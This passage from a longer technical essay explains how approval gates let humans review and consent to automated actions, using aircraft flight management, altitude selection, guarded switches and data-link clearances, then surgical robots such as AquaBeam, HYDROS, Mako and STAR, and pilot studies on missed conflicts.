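Suppose a Boeing 737's autopilot is following a route through the invented waypoints ADNAM, BOLIN, CORVO and DELTO, in that order. The aircraft is flying towards ADNAM when the controller clears the crew to fly directly to CORVO.

| Pilot's action | Flight management screen | Map and aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Press LEGS | A list of waypoints headed "ACT", for active | A solid line leads to ADNAM, and the aircraft follows it |
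| Press the key beside CORVO | CORVO appears in the entry line at the bottom | No change |
| Press the key beside the top line | CORVO moves to the top, the heading changes to "MOD", and an ERASE prompt appears. The light by the EXEC key comes on | A dashed line appears from the aircraft to CORVO, but the aircraft still flies towards ADNAM |
| Review the draft with the other pilot | No change | Both lines stay on the map |
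| Press EXEC | The heading returns to "ACT" and the light goes out | The new line becomes solid and the aircraft turns towards CORVO |

Only the last of the four key presses affects the flight path. Before that press, the pilots should check the waypoint's name against the clearance and the dashed line against where they expect CORVO to be.

The pilots need both comparisons because each reveals different errors. If one pilot picked DELTO by mistake and it lies just beyond CORVO in nearly the same direction, the dashed line will look about right, so the pilots are more likely to notice the wrong name. If the computer has found another waypoint called CORVO in a different country, the name will be correct, but the line will run off the edge of the map.

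Flying directly to CORVO removes ADNAM and BOLIN from the route, along with any altitude or speed limits attached to them. The pilots may think they are approving only a shortcut when they are also approving a different descent. A map seen from above doesn't show the change in descent, so they also have to check the altitudes in the list.

The same key can also have a delayed effect. If the autopilot is holding a heading instead of following the route, pressing EXEC changes the stored route without turning the aircraft. The aircraft turns when a pilot next tells the autopilot to follow the route, perhaps several minutes after anyone last looked at the draft.

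ERASE removes the whole change before a pilot presses EXEC. After a pilot presses EXEC, the crew have to build and execute another draft to restore ADNAM and BOLIN.

### The selected altitude

Pilots approve climbs and descents by dialing the altitude air traffic control has cleared them to into the altitude window on the mode control panel. The descent programmed in the flight management system is the proposal, and the aircraft may follow it only down to the altitude in the window.

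The FAA's AC 25.1329-1C sets out how this should work in vertical navigation, the mode in which the autopilot follows the programmed altitudes. The aircraft should not start to climb unless the window shows a higher altitude than the current one, or start to descend unless it shows a lower one. It should not pass through the selected altitude in either direction. The restrictions on descending and on passing through the selected altitude have an exception for the final approach to a runway.

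For example, a crew cruising at 35,000 feet may have programmed a descent to 8,000 feet when the controller has cleared them only to 24,000. They set 24,000 in the window, and the aircraft descends to that altitude and levels off until a pilot selects a lower one. The crew therefore approve the descent in stages, which limits the harm that a plan entered hours earlier can do.

Manufacturers differ on when the pilot has to approve a descent. On a Boeing 737, the crew can set the lower altitude well before the descent point, and the aircraft will then start down automatically. If they forget, the aircraft stays at its cruising altitude and the computer displays a reminder. On the Airbus A320, which Billings used as his example of management by consent, a pilot also has to push the altitude knob when it is time to descend. Consenting in advance is convenient if the radio is busy at the descent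 point, but waiting until then gives the pilots a better chance of noticing that something has changed since they made the plan.

The gate protects the aircraft only if the pilot enters the correct altitude. If a pilot mishears 14,000 feet as 4,000 and enters it, the aircraft will treat the wrong altitude as approved. Many airlines therefore require both pilots to check the altitude in the window against the clearance whenever one of them changes it.

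The FAA reports that crews have confused the speed and heading knobs and have selected wrong values on controls that combine several functions, such as one knob mounted around another. It recommends giving knobs different shapes and positions, and designing controls so that their shape and the force needed to move them prevent accidental operation.

As the aircraft approaches the selected altitude, the autopilot enters altitude capture, a short phase in which it levels off. Some designs have confused pilots during this phase and led them to fly through altitudes they were supposed to hold. The FAA therefore recommends that capture arm automatically and that setting a new vertical speed not cancel it. Choosing another vertical mode during capture should not stop the aircraft from levelling off either, with a few exceptions such as an approach. Otherwise, a pilot could remove the altitude limit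 by pressing a seemingly unrelated button.

A weakness that is harder to remove is that the autopilot can capture an altitude only if the aircraft is heading towards it. A pilot might command a climb at a fixed vertical speed and then select an altitude below the aircraft, which would then climb away from the selected limit. The FAA uses this example in recommending that the system clearly indicate a conflict between pilots' commands and make its default action apparent. If the default is to keep climbing, a pilot still has to act on the indication.

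The exceptions near the ground are sensible. During the final approach, pilots must be able to set the window to the altitude they would climb to if they abandoned the landing. That altitude is above the aircraft, so a strict gate would block the descent to the runway. If they do abandon the landing, the aircraft should climb even if the selected altitude is at or below its current one, because waiting for a pilot to correct the window could leave the aircraft dangerously low.

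Pilots can usually climb back after a wrongly approved descent, but another aircraft may be in the way by then.

### Guards and lift-to-move switches

Some switches need a deliberate extra movement. A guard is a hinged cover that the pilot has to lift to reach the switch. A lift-to-move switch sits in a notch, and the pilot has to pull it up before moving it sideways. Many Boeing airliners use lift-to-move switches to cut off fuel to the engines.

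If a pilot decides alone to use such a switch, there is no approval gate in the strict sense, because no machine is waiting to carry out a proposal. But many modern airliners detect a fault and display a list of actions, which may include shutting down a particular engine. The computer proposes the action, and the pilot consents by operating the switch. The pilot can see the list, the switch's label and the engine instruments, but the guard adds no information about whether the action is right.

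The FAA's example is the switch that disconnects an electrical generator from its engine. Pilots may need it if the drive between the two overheats. Many aircraft have guards over these switches because the crew cannot reconnect the drive in flight or while the engine is running. An accidental press would leave the aircraft without that generator until it landed.

Cutting off the fuel is easier to reverse in principle, because the pilot can move the switch back and the engine may restart. But the engine needs time to regain thrust. The crew may have several minutes at cruising altitude but only seconds just after take-off, when the cutoff can be practically irreversible. The switch's notch has to protect against that worse case.

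The FAA says it does not want so many guards or interlocks that a crew could not shut down an engine reliably and quickly enough in an emergency. Manufacturers also have to show that pilots can identify and use the controls needed to keep the aircraft flying safely, even in dense smoke or severe vibration, such as after an engine loses a fan blade. A hinged cover will probably pass that test more easily than a small confirmation button on a touchscreen.

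A mechanical barrier can also be missing without anyone noticing. In 2018 the FAA warned airlines about reports that some fuel switches on Boeing 737s had been installed with the locking feature disengaged. A pilot who always lifted the switch might never have discovered that it would move without being lifted.

### Two pilots and one engine shutdown

Before shutting down an engine in flight, airline crews normally confirm the choice aloud. One pilot places a hand on the control, names it and waits. The other looks at the control and the engine instruments, and says "confirmed" if they agree. The first pilot moves the control only after hearing this.

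The crew typically do this for the thrust lever first, then the fuel control and, if there is a fire, the fire handle. This is a good order because the thrust lever is the easiest to reverse. If they have chosen the healthy engine, the loss of thrust may alert them while they can still push the lever forward again. Once they have cut off the fuel, they have to restart the engine.

Procedures and training create this gate, but the aircraft will accept a shutdown from one pilot acting alone. FAA's *AC 120-71B* (2017) advises airlines on defining the duties of the monitoring pilot, the one not flying, and including them in standard procedures. An airline can therefore change the gate without changing the aircraft, but a crew in a hurry can skip it.

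A fuel switch that worked only when both pilots pressed something would be dangerous if one of them were unconscious, because the other could not operate it alone. In AC 25.1302-1, the FAA requires that if one pilot is incapacitated, the other can see, reach and use every control they need from their seat.

The second pilot's approval is useful only if it rests on separate evidence. Suppose the first pilot picks the wrong engine once in every 1,000 shutdowns. If the second pilot reads the instruments independently and catches nine in ten of those errors, the crew will shut down the wrong engine once in 10,000 shutdowns. If the second pilot just trusts the first, the rate stays at one in 1,000, although the cockpit recording will contain the word "confirmed" in both cases.

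The instruments can make an independent check easier. One of the FAA's examples is to align the needles of the engine speed gauges so that they all point the same way in normal operation. If a needle is out of line, the second pilot can see which engine differs from the others without following the first pilot's reasoning.

### Clearances by data link

Over oceans and in a growing amount of other airspace, controllers can send clearances as text instead of speaking them over the radio. The system is called controller–pilot data link communications. A chime alerts the crew, and the clearance appears on a screen. The pilots can accept it with "WILCO" (short for "will comply"), refuse it with "UNABLE", or ask for time with "STANDBY".

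If the message contains a new route, pilots on many aircraft can load it into the flight management system with one key, as a draft like the one in the CORVO example. They usually load the route, review it, accept the clearance and then execute the draft. Loading the route before accepting the clearance lets them see where it goes, and whether they have enough fuel, before they agree to fly it.

The crew therefore have to consent twice, once by sending "WILCO" to the controller and once by pressing EXEC to change the aircraft's route. If they accept the clearance and forget to execute the route, the aircraft continues on its old path while the controller expects it on the new one. If they execute it before replying, the aircraft may turn before the controller knows they have agreed. A message may also include a new altitude, which pilots typically have to set in the altitude window themselves,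 so loading and executing the route does not approve the altitude change.

The two approvals also differ in how the crew can undo them. The crew can erase a draft route or replace an executed one within the cockpit. Once they have accepted a clearance, they need the controller's agreement to change it, because the controller may already have moved other aircraft to make room.

Data link eliminates the errors pilots make when they mishear a waypoint's name over a poor radio or mistype it into the computer. But a pilot can load a route with one key without reading every part of it, which typing would require. Airlines generally ask both pilots to read the message separately before they discuss it, which restores some of the lost attention.

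EASA uses data link to illustrate the limits of certification rules. It says one pilot's misunderstanding of a clearance is no reason to require data link on every aircraft, since training and operating procedures also help prevent such errors. However, EASA now considers it often inappropriate to rely on training to make up for a design known to cause errors, an argument manufacturers once used to get such designs accepted.

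### Choosing between a barrier and a review

The choice of gate depends mainly on whether the designer wants to prevent slips or wrong decisions. In a slip, the pilot means to do one thing and does another, such as brushing against a switch or grabbing the one next to it. A guard is good at preventing slips because a stray hand is unlikely to lift a cover first. But it doesn't check whether the pilot's decision is correct, so a pilot who wrongly believes the left engine is on fire will lift the guard over that engine's switch without hesitation.

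A guard would also do little for route changes. Nearly every pilot who presses EXEC means to, and the usual danger is that the draft contains something they did not notice or did not understand. That calls for a review, which can reveal typing slips and bad decisions about the route, but only if somebody compares the draft with something else, such as the clearance or a chart.

Pilots may not always learn to do this. ACT ARC (2018), a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, found that training tended to cover how to operate information systems and use their output, with less attention to verifying that output before use. It recommended procedures and training for checking both what pilots enter and what the systems return. The finding is the committee's judgement, not a measurement of how many wrong drafts pilots execute, but it identifies a weakness that a designer cannot fix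 by adding another key.

A designer who suspects that crews are not reading the draft can have a second pilot check it against the original clearance. This takes longer than adding an "Are you sure?" prompt after EXEC, but it brings in evidence that the first pilot may have missed. With the extra prompt, the same pilot would only answer the same question again from the same screen.

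## Building the gate in a surgical robot

Surgeons cannot put back tissue they have removed, so manufacturers of surgical robots tend to require the surgeon's approval at several points in an operation. A surgeon who misses a mistake at one point may still catch it at the next.

| Point in the operation | What the robot waits for | Mistake it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | The surgeon accepts the plan | The plan is wrong for this patient |
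| Registration check | The plan lines up with the patient's anatomy | The plan is right but in the wrong place |
| Surgeon detection | Somebody is at the console | The instruments move with nobody watching |
| Enabling control | The surgeon holds down a pedal or trigger | The cut continues after the surgeon wants it to stop |
| Fault acknowledgement | Somebody confirms that they know the robot has stopped, and why | The robot restarts with the fault still there |
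| Fresh approval | The surgeon accepts a revised plan | The anatomy has moved since the last approval |

A robot may have only some of these. Plan approval and fresh approval are approval gates in the full sense, because the surgeon judges a proposal. A registration check or a sensor that detects the surgeon is closer to an interlock and may not require human judgement.

### Approving a waterjet plan

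The AquaBeam and its successor, the HYDROS, treat benign enlargement of the prostate, which makes it hard to urinate. The surgeon passes a handpiece up the urethra and an ultrasound probe into the rectum. A nozzle in the handpiece then cuts away prostate tissue with a high-pressure jet of salt water.

Innolitics' *AQUABEAM System*, a web copy of the FDA's 2017 decision summary, describes the sequence on the older machine. The surgeon finds the anatomical landmarks on live ultrasound and selects the angles and depth of the cut. The procedure cannot begin until the planning unit has sent this plan to the console. Pressing a foot pedal starts the jet, and the planning unit then displays the cut's progress and any hazard warnings.

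A bad plan can do serious harm. The FDA's *Classification of the Fluid Jet System for Prostate Tissue Removal* (2018) lists incontinence, sexual dysfunction and perforation of the bladder or rectum among the risks. Both machines limit the jet to a depth of 24.3 mm and a sweep of 225 degrees, whatever the surgeon approves. But a cut well within those limits might still go through the wall of a small prostate.

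The FDA (2024) cleared the HYDROS in August 2024. The clearance file, K240200, contains the manufacturer's comparison of the two machines, and four of the differences affect the approval.

| | AquaBeam | HYDROS |
|---|---|---|
| Screens | One monitor for the surgeon and the staff, with a keyboard and trackball | One touchscreen for the surgeon and another on the tower for the staff |
| Authorization | A "+" button on the motor unit | The surgeon's monitor only |
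| Boundary and landmarks | The surgeon marks them | The surgeon marks them, or optional AI software proposes them |
| Protected zone around the verumontanum, a small mound in the urethra | The surgeon can change its length and its orientation across the prostate | The surgeon can change only its length |

The "+" button was on the unit that drives the handpiece, so the surgeon could press it while standing at the patient. However, Innolitics describes controls on the same unit for raising and lowering the pump power, so "+" presumably also raised the power, which would make it easier to press for the wrong reason. The button was also separate from the screen that displayed the plan, so the surgeon or anyone else within reach could press it without looking at the plan.

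Moving the authorization to the surgeon's monitor puts the proposal and the button in the same place. Staff at the tower can no longer authorize the cut, whether by mistake or to save time. But a touchscreen doesn't identify who touches it, so a colleague at the same monitor could still press the button. The surgeon will also have touched that screen many times during setup and planning, and can easily press the button just to reach the next page. The "+" button felt different from the planning controls. A designer can keep some of that difference on a touchscreen by placing the approval button well away from "next" and requiring a longer press.

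Two screens create another problem if staff can edit the plan on one while the surgeon reviews it on the other. The safest design would freeze the plan during review and cancel the authorization if anyone changed the plan afterwards.

The AI feature, FirstAssist AI, works in two views. In the view across the prostate, it proposes the position of the nozzle and the boundary of the capsule, the prostate's outer layer. In the lengthwise view, it places four landmarks: the start of treatment, the bladder neck, the middle of the prostate and the end of treatment. The surgeon can adjust the landmarks, or leave the feature off and plan by hand.

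This changes the surgeon's job more than moving the button does. A surgeon who places the landmarks by hand has to find each one in the ultrasound image, and so has done much of the review before authorizing anything. With the software on, the surgeon can accept its landmarks by doing nothing. If the software places the end of the treatment 4 mm too close to the muscle that holds back urine, the screen will still show four plausible landmarks in the right order, and a surgeon who only glances at them will probably approve. To catch the error, the surgeon has to find the correct place in the image and compare it with the landmark.

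The software may still be worth having because it might place landmarks more consistently than a tired surgeon would and save time that the surgeon can spend on checking. The nozzle position deserves the closest check because the jet cuts outwards from the nozzle, so an error there could shift the whole cut. The HYDROS passed the usability tests listed in its FDA file, but passing doesn't show how often surgeons would notice a misplaced landmark.

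Fixing the orientation of the protected zone removes one setting that a surgeon could get wrong and one thing to check. This follows ISO 14971, which puts safe design ahead of human vigilance. But a surgeon who sees that the fixed orientation doesn't suit an unusual prostate can't change it, and may have to reposition the handpiece or refuse the plan.

After the jet finishes, the surgeon can end the treatment or start another pass. A second pass needs as much thought as the first, because the jet has changed the shape of the prostate and bleeding may have made the ultrasound image less clear. If the old plan is still on the screen, the surgeon may be tempted to approve it again.

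### Checking that the plan fits the patient

Surgeons using waterjet robots plan on live images, so the plan is only minutes old when cutting starts. Bone-milling robots follow a plan that the surgeon makes on a CT scan, often days earlier, so they cut in the right place only if the registration between the scan and the patient is accurate.

ROBODOC first prepared a patient's thigh bone for a hip replacement in 1992, according to *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* (Rivero-Moreno, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024). Surgeons originally put metal pins in the bone before the scan, and the robot located the pins in the operating room. With later versions, including the TSolution One, the surgeon clamps the bone in place and touches points on its surface with a probe.

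The software then looks for the rotation R and the shift t that best match the touched points p₁, p₂, … to the corresponding points q₁, q₂, … on the scan. It does so by minimizing

Σ ‖R pᵢ + t − qᵢ‖²

The distances left over after the best match give the fit error. If this error exceeds a set limit, the robot should not continue until the surgeon repeats the registration. This block should be automatic, since a surgeon who is running late may be tempted to accept a poor fit.

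The registration can be wrong even when the fit error is small. If the surgeon touches points only on the round head of the thigh bone, those points will fit almost equally well however the software rotates the bone. A rotation error of even one degree shifts a point 100 mm from the centre of rotation by about 1.7 mm. The fit error also describes only the moment of registration, so if somebody later knocks the bone or a tracker attached to it, the screen may still show the original small error.

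Surgeons can catch these errors by touching a landmark they did not use for the fit and comparing it with its position on the screen. Stryker's Mako, a robotic arm for hip and knee replacement, has a similar check. The surgeon fixes small markers, called checkpoints, to the bone and touches them again with a probe before cutting. If a checkpoint's position no longer matches the one the system recorded, something has moved and the surgeon has to find out what.

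The Mako differs from a milling robot in that the surgeon holds and guides the saw. The arm resists when the surgeon pushes the blade beyond the boundary in the approved plan. The surgeon therefore controls each movement within the approved limits, and has a chance to notice by sight or feel that the blade is in the wrong place. However, a misplaced boundary is worse than none, because the arm will resist a surgeon who tries to move the saw to the right place.

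A milling robot gives the surgeon fewer chances to notice a problem. Rivero-Moreno and colleagues write that the TSolution One cannot distinguish tissue types and carries out its scheduled cuts regardless. If the registration is wrong or a ligament is in the way, only the surgeon or a separate safety check can prevent damage.

### Holding consent during the cut

Letting go of an enabling control is quicker than finding a stop button, and it works even if the surgeon collapses. A pedal that only starts the machine may look the same but lacks this protection. The designer has to specify what happens on release, because stopping the motor, holding the arm still and withdrawing the cutter are different actions, and any of them could be wrong at a given moment.

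Industrial robots often have a three-position enabling switch. The robot moves only while the operator holds the switch in the middle position, and it stops if the operator lets go or squeezes hard. The third position exists because some people clench their hands when startled. A foot pedal is vulnerable to the same reflex, since a startled surgeon may press down harder.

Letting go also takes time. If a cutter advances at 5 mm per second, and the surgeon needs 0.8 seconds to react and the motor another 0.2 seconds to stop, the cutter will travel 5 mm after the first visible sign of trouble. That is too far if the nerve is 2 mm away, so an enabling control cannot replace approval of the plan. A foot on the pedal also doesn't prove that the surgeon is paying attention, especially late in a long cut that has gone well.

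The da Vinci, whose surgeon sits at a console away from the operating table, has an additional safeguard. Sensors in the viewer detect the surgeon's head, and the instruments stop following the hand controls when the surgeon looks away. To resume, the surgeon has to take hold of the controls and realign them with the instruments. Otherwise, an instrument inside the patient could jump to match a hand that had moved in the meantime.

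These interlocks prevent accidental movement, which suits a robot that the surgeon steers. A head sensor would be much weaker protection on a robot that executes a plan, since a surgeon can look at the screen and still not notice the plan is wrong.

### Restarting after a fault

A robot that stops because of a fault should not restart until somebody knows why it stopped, even if the fault has cleared. On the da Vinci, the user can acknowledge a recoverable fault and continue, but other faults require a restart of the whole system.

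A long-standing principle in factory safety is that resetting a machine must not itself start it. In an operating room, the surgeon would acknowledge the fault with one action and resume the cut with another. The robot should also ignore a pedal that was already down when the fault occurred, until the surgeon lifts the foot and presses again. Otherwise, a nurse who clears a message on the screen could restart the cutter while the surgeon is leaning over the patient.

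A surgeon's acknowledgement alone may not be enough to restart a bone-milling robot safely. ROBODOC and the TSolution One monitor the bone for movement and stop cutting if it shifts too far. Dismissing the message leaves the bone in its new position, so the right way to restart is to register the bone again. Surgeons can also finish with ordinary tools, and the designer should keep that option practical, because a surgeon with no other way to finish the operation is under pressure to accept whatever the robot proposes.

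If the same fault message appears in most operations and rarely indicates a real fault, staff will soon dismiss it without reading it. The designer should fix the false alarm rather than add a second confirmation.

### Asking again when tissue moves

Surgeons can clamp a bone, but soft tissue moves with every breath and shifts as the robot works on it. In *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022) tested the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), an experimental robot that handles this movement by requesting approval again. STAR sews two ends of intestine together through small openings in the abdomen.

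The robot waits for a pause in the patient's breathing, scans the tissue in three dimensions and generates two plans. One spaces the stitches evenly and the other adds stitches at the corners, which are difficult to seal. The software discards unusable plans and warns the operator if the tool seems likely to hit the tissue. The operator then selects a plan, and the robot begins to sew. Having to choose gives the operator a reason to compare the plans. But both come from the same scan, so an error in the scan could make both wrong.

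After each stitch, the robot takes another image and measures how far the markers on the tissue have moved. If any marker has moved by more than 3 mm, the robot advises the operator to make and approve a new plan. The limit is 3 mm because a larger shift exceeds half the width of the tool's jaw, and the old plan would then put stitches in the wrong place.

The software compares each new image with the one from the start of the plan, rather than the one from the previous stitch, so it can detect slow drift. If the tissue moves 0.5 mm in the same direction with every stitch, no single movement comes close to the limit, but the total exceeds it at the seventh stitch. The method could still miss a fold that forms between two markers.

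If the tissue has moved less than 3 mm, the operator sees a message that the old plan is still usable. The robot placed about 24 stitches in each piece of artificial bowel, so an operator could see this message many times in one operation. To make the occasional request for a new plan stand out, a designer should let the robot continue without a key press when little has changed.

In artificial bowel, the robot placed 83% of 118 stitches correctly at the first attempt. As an extra precaution in four live pigs, the researchers required the operator to approve each firing of the needle and to fine-tune the robot's position before the first stitch. Conditions were also harder, and the first-attempt rate fell to 66% of 86 stitches. A surgeon operating by hand on a fifth pig managed 57% of 21 stitches, but this comparison is too small to show whether the robot or the surgeon was better.

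The operator had approved the plan for every stitch that the robot misplaced. Some stitches were misplaced because of small errors in the plan, but others because the tool was slightly out of position or took too shallow a bite, which no one could have seen in the plan. Approving the needle firing lets the operator check again just before the robot pierces the tissue. The published totals do not separate mistakes that the operator stopped from those the operator repaired afterwards, so they cannot be used to calculate the share of mistakes that this second gate catches.

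The operator also cannot choose the exact moment to fire. The tissue stays still for about 1.1 seconds at the end of a breath, and the needle takes 0.5 seconds of that. An operator who waited for the pause before pressing a button would often be too late. In a case like this, it is better for the operator to consent in advance and let the machine pick the moment.

This checking takes time. The robot's operations on the pigs lasted 62 minutes on average, compared with 26 minutes for the one done by hand. Planning took 8.5 minutes and supervision 10.2 minutes, together about 30% of the total. The planning time included moving the camera and calculating the stitches, so not all of this was human review.

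An earlier version of the robot, for open surgery, had the operator monitor every sub-step, and it completed only 57.8% of stitches without adjustment. The newer robot needed less human checking and did better on artificial bowel. But its tracking and planning had also improved, so the comparison does not prove that the extra checks were useless.

### Learned robots and the missing plan

STAR can ask for approval because it plans where the stitches will go before it starts. Robots that learn from recordings of surgeons may decide on each movement as they go, in which case nobody can review a complete plan beforehand.

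In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a robot of this kind on part of a gallbladder removal. The robot uses two trained models, called policies, to choose what to do next. The high-level policy gives instructions in ordinary language, including corrections when something goes wrong, and the low-level policy turns them into movements. The robot succeeded without human intervention on all eight gallbladders tested, which were outside the body. Unlike STAR, it therefore did not need a human to approve its plan.

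That was probably deliberate. Axel Krieger worked on both robots, and an experiment on autonomy has to leave the person out at some point. A wrong cut in a gallbladder on a bench also harms nobody. The result is a poor argument for leaving out approval in patients, because eight successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 31% at the 95% confidence level.

The language instructions would be a natural place for a gate. The robot could display its next instruction, such as one to cut a duct, and wait for the surgeon to agree. This would let the surgeon catch a step that was out of order or too early. But the surgeon could not tell from the words exactly where the robot was going to cut, and would also need to see the intended position on the image. The designer would also have to decide which instructions need approval.

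*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) reports that a robot trained by machine learning removed the appendix in three of four live rabbits under "shared autonomy". Its electrosurgical tool, which cuts or seals tissue with electric current, was switched on. Shared autonomy generally means that a person and a machine divide control of a task, but it does not necessarily require the robot to wait for the person's consent at any point.

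### What the standards and the FDA require

The FDA's rules for waterjet systems do not explicitly require an approval gate. The AquaBeam was the first device of its type, so the agency wrote "special controls" that the AquaBeam and later devices of that type must meet. Manufacturers must test how accurately the jet hits its target, show in animals that it spares neighbouring tissue, and analyse the software's hazards. They must also train physicians to override or stop the cutting.

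The stopping requirement resembles management by exception. A manufacturer could meet all of these controls with a machine that planned the cut and began it without authorization. In practice, a new waterjet would normally have to be compared with one already on the market, as the HYDROS was, and the missing authorization would stand out. This gives the gate some protection, provided the reviewers notice the difference and think it important.

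The HYDROS file also includes a pass under IEC 80601-2-77, the international standard for robotically assisted surgical equipment. The standard supplements the general safety rules for electrical medical equipment and covers basic safety and "essential performance", meaning functions whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. A manufacturer should consider whether the gate is one of them. If a software crash could let the jet start without authorization, the gate needs the same engineering care as the pump.

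The technical report IEC TR 60601-4-1 divides autonomy into generating, selecting, executing and monitoring an option. When FirstAssist AI is on in the HYDROS, the software takes over part of generating the plan, while the surgeon still selects it and the robot still executes it. The gate is in the same place as before, but the surgeon has less first-hand knowledge when deciding whether to approve the plan. Lee and colleagues criticize the report for concentrating on technical measures and leaving out the interaction between people and robots, and this example supports their criticism.

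### Whether the surgeon's review is enough

Lee and colleagues accept that relying on the surgeon to make the final decision may be adequate for the robots now on the market. They doubt that this will be enough for more autonomous robots, and they want clinical evidence that such robots are safe. Only 19 of the 49 robots they reviewed had clinical testing data, although these included all three at Level 3.

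They also warn of "predicate creep". A manufacturer can often get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an earlier one, so a series of modest changes may eventually produce a very different machine. The step from the AquaBeam to the HYDROS is not alarming by itself, since the surgeon can switch the AI feature off. But if a later version made the feature standard and another removed the option to adjust the landmarks, each change might look small next to the previous model, and the surgeon would still press the same button at the end.

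Their doubt is well founded, because as the software does more of the work, the surgeon has less to compare its proposal with. However, this is their judgement about future robots, not a finding that review has failed in current ones.

There are also good reasons to keep the gate. Surgeons can often see and feel things that the robot does not measure, and they know the patient's history. Refusing a plan before the first cut usually does little harm, since the patient is stable and the surgeon can adjust the plan or operate by hand. The surgeon is mostly free of the time pressure that rules out human approval in a fighter about to hit the ground. In the pig operations, about a third of the robot's stitches needed a human correction.

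Replacing human approval is easier to justify when the approval concerns a narrow physical fact. Saeidi and colleagues plan to add a sensor that detects whether both layers of intestine are inside the jaw before the needle fires. If the sensor proves more reliable than a person watching a flat video image, the operator could stop making this check before every stitch. The operator would still need to choose between the plans, because a sensor in the jaw cannot determine whether a patient needs extra stitches at the corners.

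## Giving the approver enough information to refuse

An approver who did not make a plan has to find its mistakes from the proposal and the evidence around it. Researchers have tested this by planting errors in proposals and measuring how often people notice them. Experienced pilots and doctors miss many of these errors, and how many they miss depends partly on how the proposal reaches them.

### What pilots missed in a simulator

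Olson and Sarter (2001) ran the most direct test of management by consent, reported in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*. They had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while responding to air traffic control clearances. Each descent contained a different conflict, which the pilots could handle by refusing the proposed action or intervening in it.

In an earlier paper, Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, sorted such conflicts by where the mistake lies.

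| Conflict | What is wrong | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate goal | The clearance clashes with a regulation or another limit on the flight | An instruction to fly faster than the speed limit at that altitude |
| Impossible goal | The clearance does not fit the aircraft's current state | An instruction to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft |
| Implementation | The clearance is fine, but the automation does less than the pilot expects, does more, or does it in an unexpected way | A change of runway that also deletes altitude limits |

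The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let through actions they should have stopped. They were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts, which they were most likely to miss when the automation did more than they expected.

The runway example describes a real feature of the 757. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains that when a pilot selects a new landing runway, the flight management system deletes the altitude limits stored for the descent. This makes sense if the new runway faces the other way, since the aircraft will need a different descent. But if the controller has only moved the aircraft to a parallel runway, the controller still expects the crew to meet the old limits. Pilots often did not check for the limits, and so did not notice the deletion.

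Olson's explanation is that pilots of highly automated aircraft now look at particular indications to confirm that the aircraft is doing what they expect, instead of scanning all their instruments in turn. A pilot who has just entered a new runway in the computer checks that it appears and moves on. This check would reveal that the computer had ignored the entry, but it gives the pilot no reason to look at the altitude limits. That is probably why extra actions are harder to catch than missing ones.

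A good display can draw pilots' attention to a change they aren't expecting, but the displays in the experiment did not do this well. Nearly 25% of the pilots who opened a page with the information they needed to detect one error still missed the error. Olson blames the layout, which was cluttered with numbers that looked alike. Those pilots had already opened the right page, so telling them to check more carefully would probably not have helped much.

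Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots with high trust in air traffic control were worse at detecting conflicts, as were pilots with low trust in automation. The first result makes sense because some of the conflicts were in the clearance itself. The second is surprising, since distrust should make people check more carefully. Perhaps pilots who distrust the automation use it less and have a weaker idea of what it will do. Whatever the reason, designers cannot rely on an approver's scepticism to ensure that problems are caught.

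Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft type were the least likely to detect inappropriate behaviour by the automated data link system. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training but had not yet gained enough experience to replace it.

### Showing what will change

The obvious remedy for unexpected changes is to list them. Suppose a crew changes from runway 27L to the parallel runway 27R during descent. A screen that displays only "27R" repeats what the pilots already know. A more useful proposal would also list the changes they might not expect.

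| | Now | After approval |
|---|---|---|
| Runway | 27L | 27R |
| Altitude at BOLIN | At or above 9,000 feet | No limit |
| Altitude at CORVO | 6,000 feet | No limit |

The pilots now find out that the change would remove the limits even if they didn't suspect it. They can then refuse the change or restore the limits before approving it.

A new route over an ocean alters dozens of predicted times and fuel figures, and a long list of harmless changes would be as hard to read as the cluttered page in Olson's experiment. The designer should therefore start the list with changes that the approver did not request and any that remove a limit or come close to one. Small changes in arrival time can go on another page.

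Olson adds that automated systems tend to give plenty of feedback on what they are doing but little on why. In the runway case, it would help to tell the pilot briefly that the computer has deleted the limits because it assumes a new descent. A pilot making a sidestep to a parallel runway could then see at once that the assumption is false, without knowing anything about the software.

Olson says that when a person has to combine several values, as in judging a descent path, a graphic is often easier to process than the same data in numbers. A side view of the descent would show a missing altitude limit as a change in the line, which the overhead map does not.

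In a 1992 experiment on data link, Hahn and Hansman gave pilots unacceptable clearances by voice, as text and as graphics, and recorded whether the pilots noticed the problem. They concluded that text and graphics had complementary advantages and that a combination might work best. This fits the earlier CORVO example, in which the pilots needed both the waypoint's name and the line on the map.

This research is divided on whether the computer should load clearances by itself. Hahn and Hansman found signs that automatic loading might be better than manual programming, perhaps because it left pilots free to think about where the new route would take them. In Olson's experiment, pilots whose clearances loaded automatically into the flight management system and mode panel knew less about their aircraft's current state. They were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above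 them. When the aircraft then climbed unexpectedly, they reacted late or in the wrong way, for example by looking for a fault in an autopilot that was working properly.

Both findings can be right, because automatic loading may free pilots to think about the route and still leave them unaware of a number they need, as with their own altitude in Olson's study. A system that loads clearances automatically should therefore display the current value next to the proposed one.

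The computer should also reject some clearances outright. Comparing a cleared altitude with the current one takes a single subtraction, so the computer can check every clearance and flag any descent to an altitude above the current one before requesting approval. The pilots then have fewer conflicts to find, and those that remain are more likely to need human judgement.

### When the computer suggests first

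People may use even a clear display poorly, because a suggestion can change what they look at. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, a computer system for planning routes around bad weather. Ten pilots used each of the system's three versions, and all 30 worked through the same four cases.

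With the first version, pilots sketched their own routes on a map and the computer calculated the fuel and time. The second version could also suggest a route if the pilot asked for one and set limits on turbulence and precipitation. The third also suggested a route automatically as soon as it detected a problem with the original one.

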